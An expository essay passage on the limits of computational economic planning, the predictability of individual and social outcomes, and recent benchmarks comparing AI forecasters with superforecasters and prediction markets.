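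A better reasoner could help by noticing structure in the problem that others have missed. Cwik and Engelhardt recount such a case in *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (2023). In 2013 Lucas Engelhardt calculated that the world's top 500 supercomputers together would take 10.5 quintillion years to distribute 80,000 kinds of goods among six billion consumers. Allin Cottrell replied in 2021 that Engelhardt's algorithm did not fit the problem, and offered another that could run on a single machine performing 10^15 operations a second. Methods for ordinary planning have improved too. The mathematician Martin Grötschel observed that a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, thanks to both faster computers and better algorithms. AI might contribute more to planning by improving the methods than by doing the arithmetic.

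### The cost of asking

Even honest people who know exactly what they want still have to tell the planner. In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) compared a process in which everyone reports to the planner once with one in which people respond to each other over several rounds.

In their simpler setting there are n people and n goods, each person wants any one item from a private list, and the planner tries to satisfy as many people as possible. With a million people, naming one item takes about 20 bits. If everyone names a random item from their list and the planner must then decide, the result is guaranteed only to be within a factor of about 1,000 of the best (the square root of n, ignoring constants). No other short message does much better. With two rounds of messages the factor falls to about 100, and with five to about 10.

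People can get close to the best result with an auction. Prices start at zero, everyone still without an item requests one of the best deals at current prices, and the price of each requested item goes up a little. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n.

The saving is exponential, but a modern planner could do without it for this problem. A complete list needs one bit per good, so a million people could send their lists for a million goods in about 125 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The theorem matters more when people value combinations of goods. Fifty items form about 10^15 possible bundles, and nobody can report a separate value for each. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that one round of messages of any manageable length cannot guarantee a result within a factor of about m^¼ of the best for m items, even when a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts.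 For 10,000 items, that factor is about 10. Interactive methods can guarantee at least half the best value.

This counts against a planner who collects one enormous report and then issues orders, but not against one who announces prices and adjusts them in response to what people say. Dobzinski and colleagues note in a footnote that interactive planning of the kind Lange proposed can essentially simulate a market, so their theorem does not separate the two. An AI planner that could question millions of people at once would also be interactive.

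### A simulated contest

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), a preprint from June 2026, compared a planner with two markets in the same simulated economies, each with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner's demand figures were off by about 3 percent on average. It solved the input equations described above and gave priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms and prices adjusted over ten rounds. The second market, called the "meta-market", had smoother prices and more hedging against shortages. A separate program then scored the results by combining eleven kinds of harm, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and rights violations, under 25 sets of weights.

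The planner performed best every time. Its average loss over ten economies was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the meta-market, and the figures were almost the same in five more economies. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8 percent of essential demand unmet, while the market left 78 percent. A search for disruptions that would make the planner lose found none, but it ran for only 18 steps for each type of economy.

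Fernández Salguero himself explains why this is weak evidence for planning. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, so in a typical economy about 41 percent of sectors had no firm, and no firm could enter them, while the planner supplied every sector. The planner also had the table of inputs, which the firms did not use, and the program set the planner's rights violations at zero whatever it did. The numbers did not come from any real economy, and most of the supposedly new test economies came from the same families as the earlier ones.

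Despite the paper's title, the contest also left out polycentric planning, in which many regional and local bodies make their own decisions. Regional information reached the planner as an average, and no region had a budget or could appeal. The most solid finding is that solving the input equations for 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second. Fernández Salguero concludes that data, incentives and conflicting aims are bigger obstacles than computation.

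### What should the plan maximise?

In the workshop, tripling the value of a blanket from 3 points to 9 changes the best plan to 50 blankets and no coats. Each plan is correct for the values the solver was given. A national planner would need to set such values for billions of goods, and Shalizi argues that nobody has real preferences about more than a tiny share of them. A company avoids this problem because it can aim for profit, calculated at market prices. Kantorovich avoided it by fixing the proportions of goods in advance, such as three nappies to every towel, but somebody then has to choose the proportions.

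If parliament voted only on broad totals, the officials or AI filling in the details would still have to choose whose needs come first. A total for clothing, for example, does not settle how many coats to make in children's sizes. Samothrakis proposes software that would learn people's needs from their purchases, their answers to direct questions and their votes. He limits his scheme to basic goods such as food, on which he expects people's priorities to be similar, and leaves scarce goods to the market. Purchases also reflect what people can afford, so a planner that copied them would carry existing inequalities into the plan.

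Planners must also decide which values the plan may trade against others. Fernández Salguero's scoring program adds up weighted harms, so enough extra output can offset a violation of someone's rights. He suggests discarding any plan that violates rights before comparing the rest. A computer can apply either rule, and the two can lead to different plans from the same data.

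## How far can the behaviour of people and societies be predicted at all?

A planner that has chosen its aims and has enough computing power still needs to know how people will respond. If it makes 40 coats and only 25 people want one, the plan fails no matter how well it was computed. Better forecasting or better records would remove some of this uncertainty, but the rest might be impossible to remove, even with more capable AI.

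An outcome's prediction ceiling is the best accuracy that any method could reach, given the data that anyone can obtain. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers can use an estimate of the ceiling to judge whether to keep working on their methods. There is room to improve if the best forecasts fall far short of the ceiling, but forecasts already close to it can't get much better, even if they are poor.

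### Where forecasting errors come from

Suppose a school district predicts pupils' grades from family income and earlier test scores. Two pupils with the same income and scores get the same forecast, but they may not get the same grades. The best forecast for everyone in their position is the group's average. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, use this to split the expected squared error in two:

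E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Y is the outcome, X is everything the forecaster knows about a person, and f(X) is the forecast. The last term is learning error, the gap between the forecast and the true average for people who look identical in the data. Better methods and records on more people reduce it. The term before it is irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among those identical-looking people. It sets the upper limit on accuracy because no method can reduce it using the same information about each person.

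Better data can reduce what is called irreducible error. If a school district also recorded which pupils had a quiet place to study, it could distinguish between some pupils whose records are otherwise the same. But part of the error comes from things that happen after the forecast, which no earlier record could contain. A bad forecast may therefore call for a better model, better data or lower expectations.

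Collecting more facts about each person also has a drawback, because the model then has more quantities to estimate from the same number of people. The working-paper version, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), gives the example of a linear model that lets any two facts interact. With 1,000 facts per person, such a model has 500,500 quantities to estimate, while surveys that follow families for years rarely cover more than a few thousand people.

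### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of how well researchers can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge. It used data from a study that had followed the families of American children born in large cities around 2000 since the children's birth, asking about income, health, schooling, parents' relationships and much else. In the challenge, 160 teams received the data up to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had faced eviction, a caregiver had lost a job, or a caregiver had taken job training.

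The sample contained 4,242 families and 12,942 variables. Teams trained their models on half of the families, and the organisers held back 1,591 families for the final test. They scored entries by R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best R² for grades was 0.19, which means the typical error (root-mean-square error) was only 10 percent smaller than that from guessing the average grade for every child. Scores for the other outcomes were low too, although *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is hard to compare between a common event such as job training and a rare one such as eviction.

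To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother sent him back upstairs and his grades recovered. A girl they call Hennessey got 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71. At nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, but it didn't convey that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out.

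A better survey might have caught Hennessey's situation, but no survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded Charles's move to the basement. The interviews did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The interviews are weaker evidence about causes, because many boys play video games in basements and still pass, and an explanation found afterwards can look more decisive than it was.

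Predictions were also poor for a much larger set of outcomes than those six. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a regression on a single variable was 0.01.

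Some outcomes were much easier to predict. R² reached 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes change slowly or follow a regular course, so simple rules predict them fairly well. A model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted height nearly as well as the best of the thousands of models.

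These results cover one American survey, a six-year gap and standard machine-learning methods. Cantrell and colleagues did not test newer models that are first trained on many other tables of data. They have used only half of the families so far and plan to repeat the analysis on the other half. Most importantly, a low R² does not show whether the models, the data or chance is limiting prediction.

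### A ceiling for births

For births, unusually, researchers can estimate part of the luck separately. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. One version used a survey with 1,382 people whose outcomes were known. The other used government registers covering about 6 million people, with records on work, income, housing and relatives that mostly went back to the mid-1990s.

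The contest used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted parents who had a child with the share of actual new parents whom the model found. A perfect score is 1. The best model scored 0.59 with the registers and 0.76 with the survey. Part of the difference arose because new parents were more common in the survey sample, but the survey model still scored between 0.63 and 0.68 after adjustments for this.

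The survey data included whether and when people intended to have children, which the register data lacked. A model that used only these answers scored 0.64. Training on more people would not have made up for the missing information, since the best register model improved little beyond about 100,000 people.

To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone knows whether they want a child within three years and never changes their mind. Chance affects only how soon a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy lasts, and whether contraception fails. A forecaster who knows everyone's age, partnership and intentions scores 0.88 to 0.96 for the register population and 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey sample. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many births result from failed contraception. The real ceiling is probably lower, because people change their minds and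 lose jobs and partners. Still, the gap between 0.76 and these scores suggests that better data or methods could improve predictions.

Richer data have improved predictions elsewhere. Life2vec, a model that Germans Savcisens and colleagues presented in 2024, treats the jobs, income, health records and addresses in Denmark's registers as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. It predicted early deaths better than the methods its developers compared it with. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment did.

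But a version of life2vec adapted to the Dutch registers scored only 0.57 on births, slightly below a conventional model built from decision trees. An adapted language model also scored 0.57. The contest took place in 2024, so stronger models might do better now. The contest data left out medical records, which are more useful for predicting deaths than most things in a register. The Danish success may therefore owe as much to the outcome being predicted and the data available as to the model.

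### When people copy each other

Luck matters more when people influence one another. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million posts from February 2015 to predict how many times Twitter users would share a link, using only information available before it was posted. Facts about the content, including how the same link had done before, gave an R² below 0.05. Adding facts about the user raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data. How widely others had shared the user's earlier posts predicted sharing almost as well as all the other facts combined.

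Martin and colleagues then simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. This let them start the same link from the same user 1,000 times and see how much the results varied by chance. When all links were equally infectious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions could reach an R² of 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15 percent around its average, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, probably because more infectious links produce larger and more erratic cascades. Errors in measuring infectiousness lowered it further.

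These ceilings come from a simple model of contagion, and a more realistic model could give different numbers. But they show that even a forecaster who knows everything about a link and its author may be unable to predict how far it will spread. Forecasts improve a lot when the forecaster can watch the first hours of a cascade. That is too late to help design the post, but it helps in deciding what to do next.

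### Individuals and totals

A government planning school places needs to know how many children there will be, not which couples will have them. If a million people each have an independent 15 percent chance of becoming parents, the expected number of new parents is 150,000, and the actual number will typically differ from that by only about 360 because individual luck mostly cancels out. Cantrell and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect within single lives, where scores that combined several survey answers were more predictable than single answers.

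People's luck cancels out only while it is independent. If a recession lowers everyone's chance from 15 to 14 percent, the total falls by 10,000, or 28 times the typical random movement. Copying has a similar effect, because one person's choice then shifts thousands of others. Shared shocks and fashions are therefore often the hard part of forecasting a society, even when statisticians can estimate ordinary totals very accurately.

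### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Some systems are hard to predict even though they involve no luck at all. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially. A forecast stays useful for roughly

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

where λ is the rate at which errors grow. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. That makes λ equal to ln 5, or about 1.6 per collision. An error the size of an atom grows as large as a disk after 12 collisions. The table applies the formula to other starting errors, taking an atom as 0.1 nanometres wide, which implies a disk of about 2.4 centimetres.

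| Initial error | Collisions until the error is as large as a disk |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2.0 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.3 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 12.0 |

Exponential improvement in measurement extends the forecast only linearly. Measuring to the nanometre instead of the millimetre is a million times more precise, but it extends the forecast by only about nine collisions. If AI helped engineers double the precision every year, the forecast would lengthen by less than half a collision a year.

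In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue more generally that chaos limits what even a superintelligence could predict, because quantum uncertainty prevents it from measuring anything perfectly. They define a superintelligence as a system with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. For example, they say weather simulations become less useful than historical averages after about 10 days. They think chaos in the brain probably also makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

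They accept that this is much harder to prove for brains than for pinball. They also accept that a forecaster can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system without being able to predict the details, as with climate and weather. That fails if the statistics shift unpredictably, and whether an economy's do is an open question. The pinball figure can't settle it, because nothing suggests that errors about an economy grow fivefold in any particular period.

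### Predicting and steering

Chaos does not make ambitious plans impossible, since people live among chaotic systems and have still travelled to the Moon. To show that a more capable AI would gain little, a sceptic would have to argue that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding, and unpredictable weather is not evidence of that.

Several commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post raise the more practical objection that success depends more on steering events than on predicting them. A skilled pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it. A reader of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* applies the same point to life in general, arguing that it is usually better to avoid a situation that demands genius than to have the genius to cope with it. An AI could likewise recommend flood defences that work in any likely weather, without forecasting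 when the next storm will come.

Frequent correction also shortens the forecast that a controller needs. Suppose a machine could measure the ball and nudge it after every collision, leaving an error of 1 millimetre each time. The error would grow to 5 millimetres by the next collision, and the machine would cut it back to 1. It could continue indefinitely, whereas a forecast starting from the same error is useless after two collisions. If the machine could act only after every third collision, the error would reach 12.5 centimetres before each correction, and the ball might be anywhere. Some systems need even less monitoring. Rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, although its free motion is chaotic.

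This approach works best when information is fresh, policy changes take effect quickly and the government can undo its mistakes. With a congestion toll, an AI administrator could count cars every few minutes, change the toll and see the effect the same day. The approach does not suit a railway tunnel, because the city has to commit the money years before the first passenger arrives. Interest rates are somewhere in between, since they take many months to affect prices.

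People can also resist control. One commenter argues that opponents who observe and react faster can counter the moves of a much cleverer controller, and that a chaotic system drifts off course once the controller loses contact with it. A ruler might respond by making people easier to predict. A curfew, for example, makes midnight traffic much easier to forecast, but it does so by keeping people at home who wanted to go out.

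### Forecasts that change behaviour

Unlike a pinball, people react to forecasts and policies about them. Because of this tendency, called reflexivity, a model that fits the past perfectly can still predict badly. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic policy in 1976. In older data, higher inflation often went with lower unemployment, partly because rising prices caught workers by surprise. But that pattern depended on the old policy. If a government keeps inflation high to create jobs, workers come to expect it and demand higher wages, so the extra jobs disappear.

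To solve this, the forecaster needs either to know how people form their expectations or to have data from the new policy. Stockholm obtained such data by running its congestion charge as a trial. More data from the old policy would not solve the problem, however much an AI collected.

Public forecasts raise a similar problem, but it often has a solution. Imagine an app that forecasts how many cars will use a bridge at 8 am. More drivers stay away when the forecast is higher, so if the app announces p cars, 9,000 − 0.5p actually come. If it announces 8,000, only 5,000 come. If it announces 6,000, exactly 6,000 come, so the forecast is correct even though everybody has seen it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct in this way whenever the outcome has upper and lower limits and people's response to the forecast has no sudden jumps.

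The app still has to find the forecast that remains correct after drivers react to it. If it announces the previous day's traffic each morning, its forecasts run 8,000, 5,000, 6,500, 5,750 and so on towards 6,000. If drivers react more strongly, so that a forecast of p leads to 15,000 − 1.5p drivers, the correct forecast is still 6,000, but a first forecast of 7,000 leads to 4,500, then 8,250, then 2,625, with ever larger errors. An app that knew how drivers respond could solve the equation and announce 6,000 on the first day.

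Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) generalised this in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model stable if it is the best fit to the behaviour that results from using it. Repeated retraining is certain to reach a stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε is how strongly behaviour responds to the model, and γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the error measure. For the bridge, with squared error, the condition holds if raising the forecast by 100 cars changes the traffic by fewer than 100.

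Sometimes no forecast would still be correct after people reacted to it. If 3,000 cars use a road whenever a traffic app forecasts more than 6,000, and 9,000 use it otherwise, every number the app could announce is wrong. The app could avoid this by giving different drivers different forecasts, but it would then be directing the traffic. In other cases, more than one forecast could prove correct. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it may fail. If they believe it is safe, it survives. An AI whose forecasts everyone trusted could make either forecast come true, so choosing which to publish would be a decision about the bank's future, even if the AI were officially only an adviser.

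### Is the problem a lack of data?

In *The AI Calculation Debate*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that AI will fail at some predictions because it lacks the necessary data, much as Hayek thought planners lacked it. He allows that AI may still narrow the range of probabilities.

The Dutch contest supports him up to a point. One question about intentions improved predictions more than millions of extra records did, so the kind of data mattered more than the amount or the choice of algorithm. The contest also shows that some gaps in the data are easy to fill. The registers didn't record people's intentions because nobody had asked about them, and a government could add the question.

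"Lack of data" is a less useful diagnosis for the other cases. When Charles was nine, no one could have recorded his term in the basement because it had not happened yet. In the simulated cascades, the forecaster had complete data on the starting conditions and still could not predict the result. On the bridge, the number of cars depends on the forecast itself, so the app has to account for drivers' reactions and may have no correct number to announce. Sunstein's conclusion that AI will fail at some predictions holds in all these cases, but a government can collect the missing data only for the first kind of gap, the unasked question.

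His concession about probabilities matters for governing because a forecaster who is unreliable about single cases can still get the odds right. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter model that explained only about a third of the variation in individual cascades, although its predictions matched the actual sizes almost perfectly on average. Many public decisions need only reliable odds. A hospital that expects between 500 and 1,500 patients must either pay for beds that may stand empty or risk turning people away. If better forecasting narrows the range to between 900 and 1,100, the hospital can afford to prepare for the worst case without knowing who will fall ill.

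## How well do AI systems forecast social and political events now?

Many public decisions depend on how likely an event is, so a test of forecasters has to score probabilities as well as yes-or-no guesses. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A lower score is better.

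Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that parliament will pass a budget by June and a 30 percent chance that the prime minister will resign by then. The budget passes and the prime minister stays. The gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.2 and 0.3, and the Brier score is the average of their squares, 0.04 and 0.09, which is 0.065. If the prime minister had resigned, the score would have been 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50 percent.

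*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows why forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p equals q. The second remains even for a perfect forecaster and is largest for events close to a coin toss. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, or questions of similar difficulty.

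### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a test made up of questions about events that have not happened yet. A program generates some of the questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. FRI compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

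In 2024 the superforecasters clearly beat every language model. A later update from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. Language models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so FRI projected that they would catch up in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

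The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which performed best, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from markets.

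"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". FRI's tests gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.41, so gaps of the size observed could easily arise by chance between equally good forecasters, but they could also arise between forecasters who differ slightly in skill.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has raised two objections. The first, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), is that people were citing a leaderboard made up only of data-series questions, where a machine that can look up thousands of figures has an obvious advantage. In April, superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where higher is better. Cassi's result in July largely answered this first objection. The second, in *Not So Fast*, is that FRI last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate how well superforecasters would have done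 on today's questions. That objection still stands. FRI accepts that the estimate grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

Another weakness of market questions is that ForecastBench gives entrants the market's current price, so an AI can do well by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of scores up to 11 August, found that 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given. After a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once, none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On these questions, AI and superforecasters are therefore about equally accurate, and either could have done roughly as well by copying the price.

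### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems compete. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast events including the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The winner, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

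Finishing first among hundreds of entrants takes some luck as well as skill, and the people who enter may not be the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of those start-ups, compares such results to exhibition matches.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie.

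| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The bots fell further behind the professionals in early 2025 but had almost caught up by spring 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027, so the bots closed most of the gap well before that date. But when Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

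Much of the bots' strength seems to come from thorough research. For one recent cup question, an AI read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. A builder interviewed for *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) described a bot that took a picture of a web page and counted the dots on a map to find how many cities it showed. Few people would do that for every question. More thorough research would help governments with some questions and not others, but officials often have to decide before anyone has read everything relevant.

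### Against prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the price implies that the event is about 60 percent likely.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six language models on 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. On questions settled after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who always gave the overall share of events that happened as the probability would have scored about 0.216. The newer and more expensive Claude models did no better than the others, and Li and colleagues concluded that better reasoning does not produce better forecasts.

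That conclusion is too broad. The models had to answer from memory, with no access to news, and several stronger models have appeared since. Although the questions came from a market, Li and colleagues did not compare the models with its prices, so their results don't show whether AI can forecast better than a market.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) made that comparison with newer models that could search for information. It used 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, of which 54 matched a Polymarket contract. The software blocked known prediction-market sites so that the models could not look up the price. All eight models did worse than the market without research. When they could do research, six came close to the market's accuracy, and the best three scored slightly higher.

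But 54 questions are too few to establish a small lead. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 questions to detect a Brier advantage of 0.02 over the market with reasonable confidence, and four times as many to detect one of 0.01.

Matching the market also leaves a lot of uncertainty. On the full set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with a Brier score of about 0.17. Its error was less than a third lower than that of always forecasting 50 percent. On about a quarter of the questions, the models scored worse on average than the 50 percent forecast, with or without research. Some of these failures came from relying on the same sources. For example, every published forecast overestimated a film's opening weekend, and the models found those forecasts and repeated the mistake. On geopolitical questions, research helped little or even made forecasts worse, perhaps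 because much of what the models found was commentary and rival predictions.

Trading profits are a less reliable guide to forecasting skill than Brier scores, because profit also depends on how much a trader stakes and when, and because people hear more about the winners. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe an earlier experiment in which six language models traded with real money for 57 days and each lost between 16 and 31 percent on Kalshi, another prediction market.

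### How tests can mislead

ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests use questions about future events, so nobody can know the answers yet. Researchers must then wait for the outcomes. Those who want quicker results test models on past events instead, but the answers can leak to the model. Its training data may include reports of the event. A search engine may also return an old article that its publisher has since updated, or rank a page highly because of what happened later.

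Even the wording of a question can reveal its answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write training questions from news articles. Training made their model a worse forecaster when they left in questions that hinted at the answer, possibly because it learned to look for hints.

Small leaks of later information matter when forecasters' scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an earlier claim of parity, based on past questions, in which an AI scored 0.108 and superforecasters 0.111. The developers found leaks in 1.65 percent of the search results. Wang and colleagues took more precautions, choosing a date after the models' initial training data ended and having a separate model screen each web page for later information. It rejected 16 percent of about 300,000 pages. An archive of pages saved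 before 1 July alone produced about four fifths of the improvement, which suggests that leaks explain little of it.

The choice of questions introduces another bias. Chandak and colleagues note that forecasting platforms have too many questions about American politics and their own specialities, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on Kalshi. The questions also need a clear answer by a set date. "Will the central bank cut rates in September?" meets this requirement, but "Will this school reform make children better readers?" would meet it only after somebody had chosen a test, a date and a comparison group.

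### Forecasting the effect of a policy

The school question is closer to what a government needs to know. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions about what will happen if the government takes a given course.

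Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test FRI ran about a year before the essay appeared, in November 2026. FRI specialists expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters, and they were working on a new test.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a government. Suppose an official asks whether traffic will be heavier next year if the city raises its congestion charge. The right answer may be yes, because cities tend to raise charges when traffic is growing. But the official wanted to know how the increase itself would affect traffic. That requires comparing the same city's traffic with and without the increase, and only one of those cases will happen.

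An AI could try to separate the two by forecasting outcomes under many combinations of circumstances, such as a growing or shrinking population and cheap or expensive petrol, and then changing only the charge. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine. The method still depends on including the factors that matter. FRI is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test causal forecasts directly. Unlike governments, researchers using the game can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on.

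### Predicting experiments and imitating respondents

In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans, which had 105,165 participants in total. The experiments assigned treatments at random, which separates cause from coincidence. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and it was 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the training data.

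A high correlation shows that a model can distinguish stronger effects from weaker ones, but the model can still get their sizes wrong. If three messages raise support for a tax by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and the model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect, yet every forecast is five times the real effect. Survey experiments also mostly measure people's answers soon after they read something, which may differ from how they behave once they have to pay the tax.

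Also in 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans to build a simulation of each person. The simulations predicted participants' answers to a long-running national survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Later work gives reason to be cautious about replacing survey respondents entirely. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) reviews studies in which simulated answers varied too little, exaggerated differences between groups, or changed with the wording of the prompt. A 2026 study found that simulated data could look realistic and still get the relationships between answers wrong. Those relationships matter for policy, for example when a government wants to know whether poorer drivers object more to a toll.

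Wei and Zhu propose using real interviews to correct the model. Suppose a model predicts from census records that 60 percent of a city supports a toll. For the people a survey reaches, it predicts 62 percent, but only 55 percent say yes. The model is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the city is 53 percent. Better predictions reduce the number of interviews needed. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation in answers, n interviews give about the same precision as n/(1 − R²) interviews without the model.

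They tested this on 83 outcomes from two American surveys of opinion and health. For estimating averages, conventional statistical models improved precision by as much as adding about 7 to 12 percent more interviews would, and language models added less. Gains were generally smaller for relationships between variables. A survey of 1,000 people would become about as precise as one of 1,100, which saves money but still requires nearly all the interviews. These models used only facts such as age and income. Park's simulations drew on a two-hour interview with each person, but a government conducting such interviews could ask people about the toll directly.

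### Long horizons, rare events and untried policies

The summer Metaculus Cup covered four months, but a government building a railway needs forecasts that reach decades ahead. Yann Riviere, who works for the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. Testing them on old questions does not help much, because a recent model's training text already includes the outcomes.

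Brier scores also barely penalize errors in forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose a city has a 1 in 100 chance of a severe flood each year, and a forecaster says 1 in 1,000. By the formula above, the error raises the forecaster's expected score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or less than 0.0001. A test with a few hundred such questions would probably not detect it. A city that relied on the forecast would underestimate its expected flood damage by a factor of ten.

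Untried policies are harder still to forecast, because good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. Even a close precedent can mislead. Swedish drivers, for example, responded less to higher congestion charges than to the original ones. The unpublished experiments in Hewitt's study were new to GPT-4, but a new survey question differs much less from past experience than a new tax system does.

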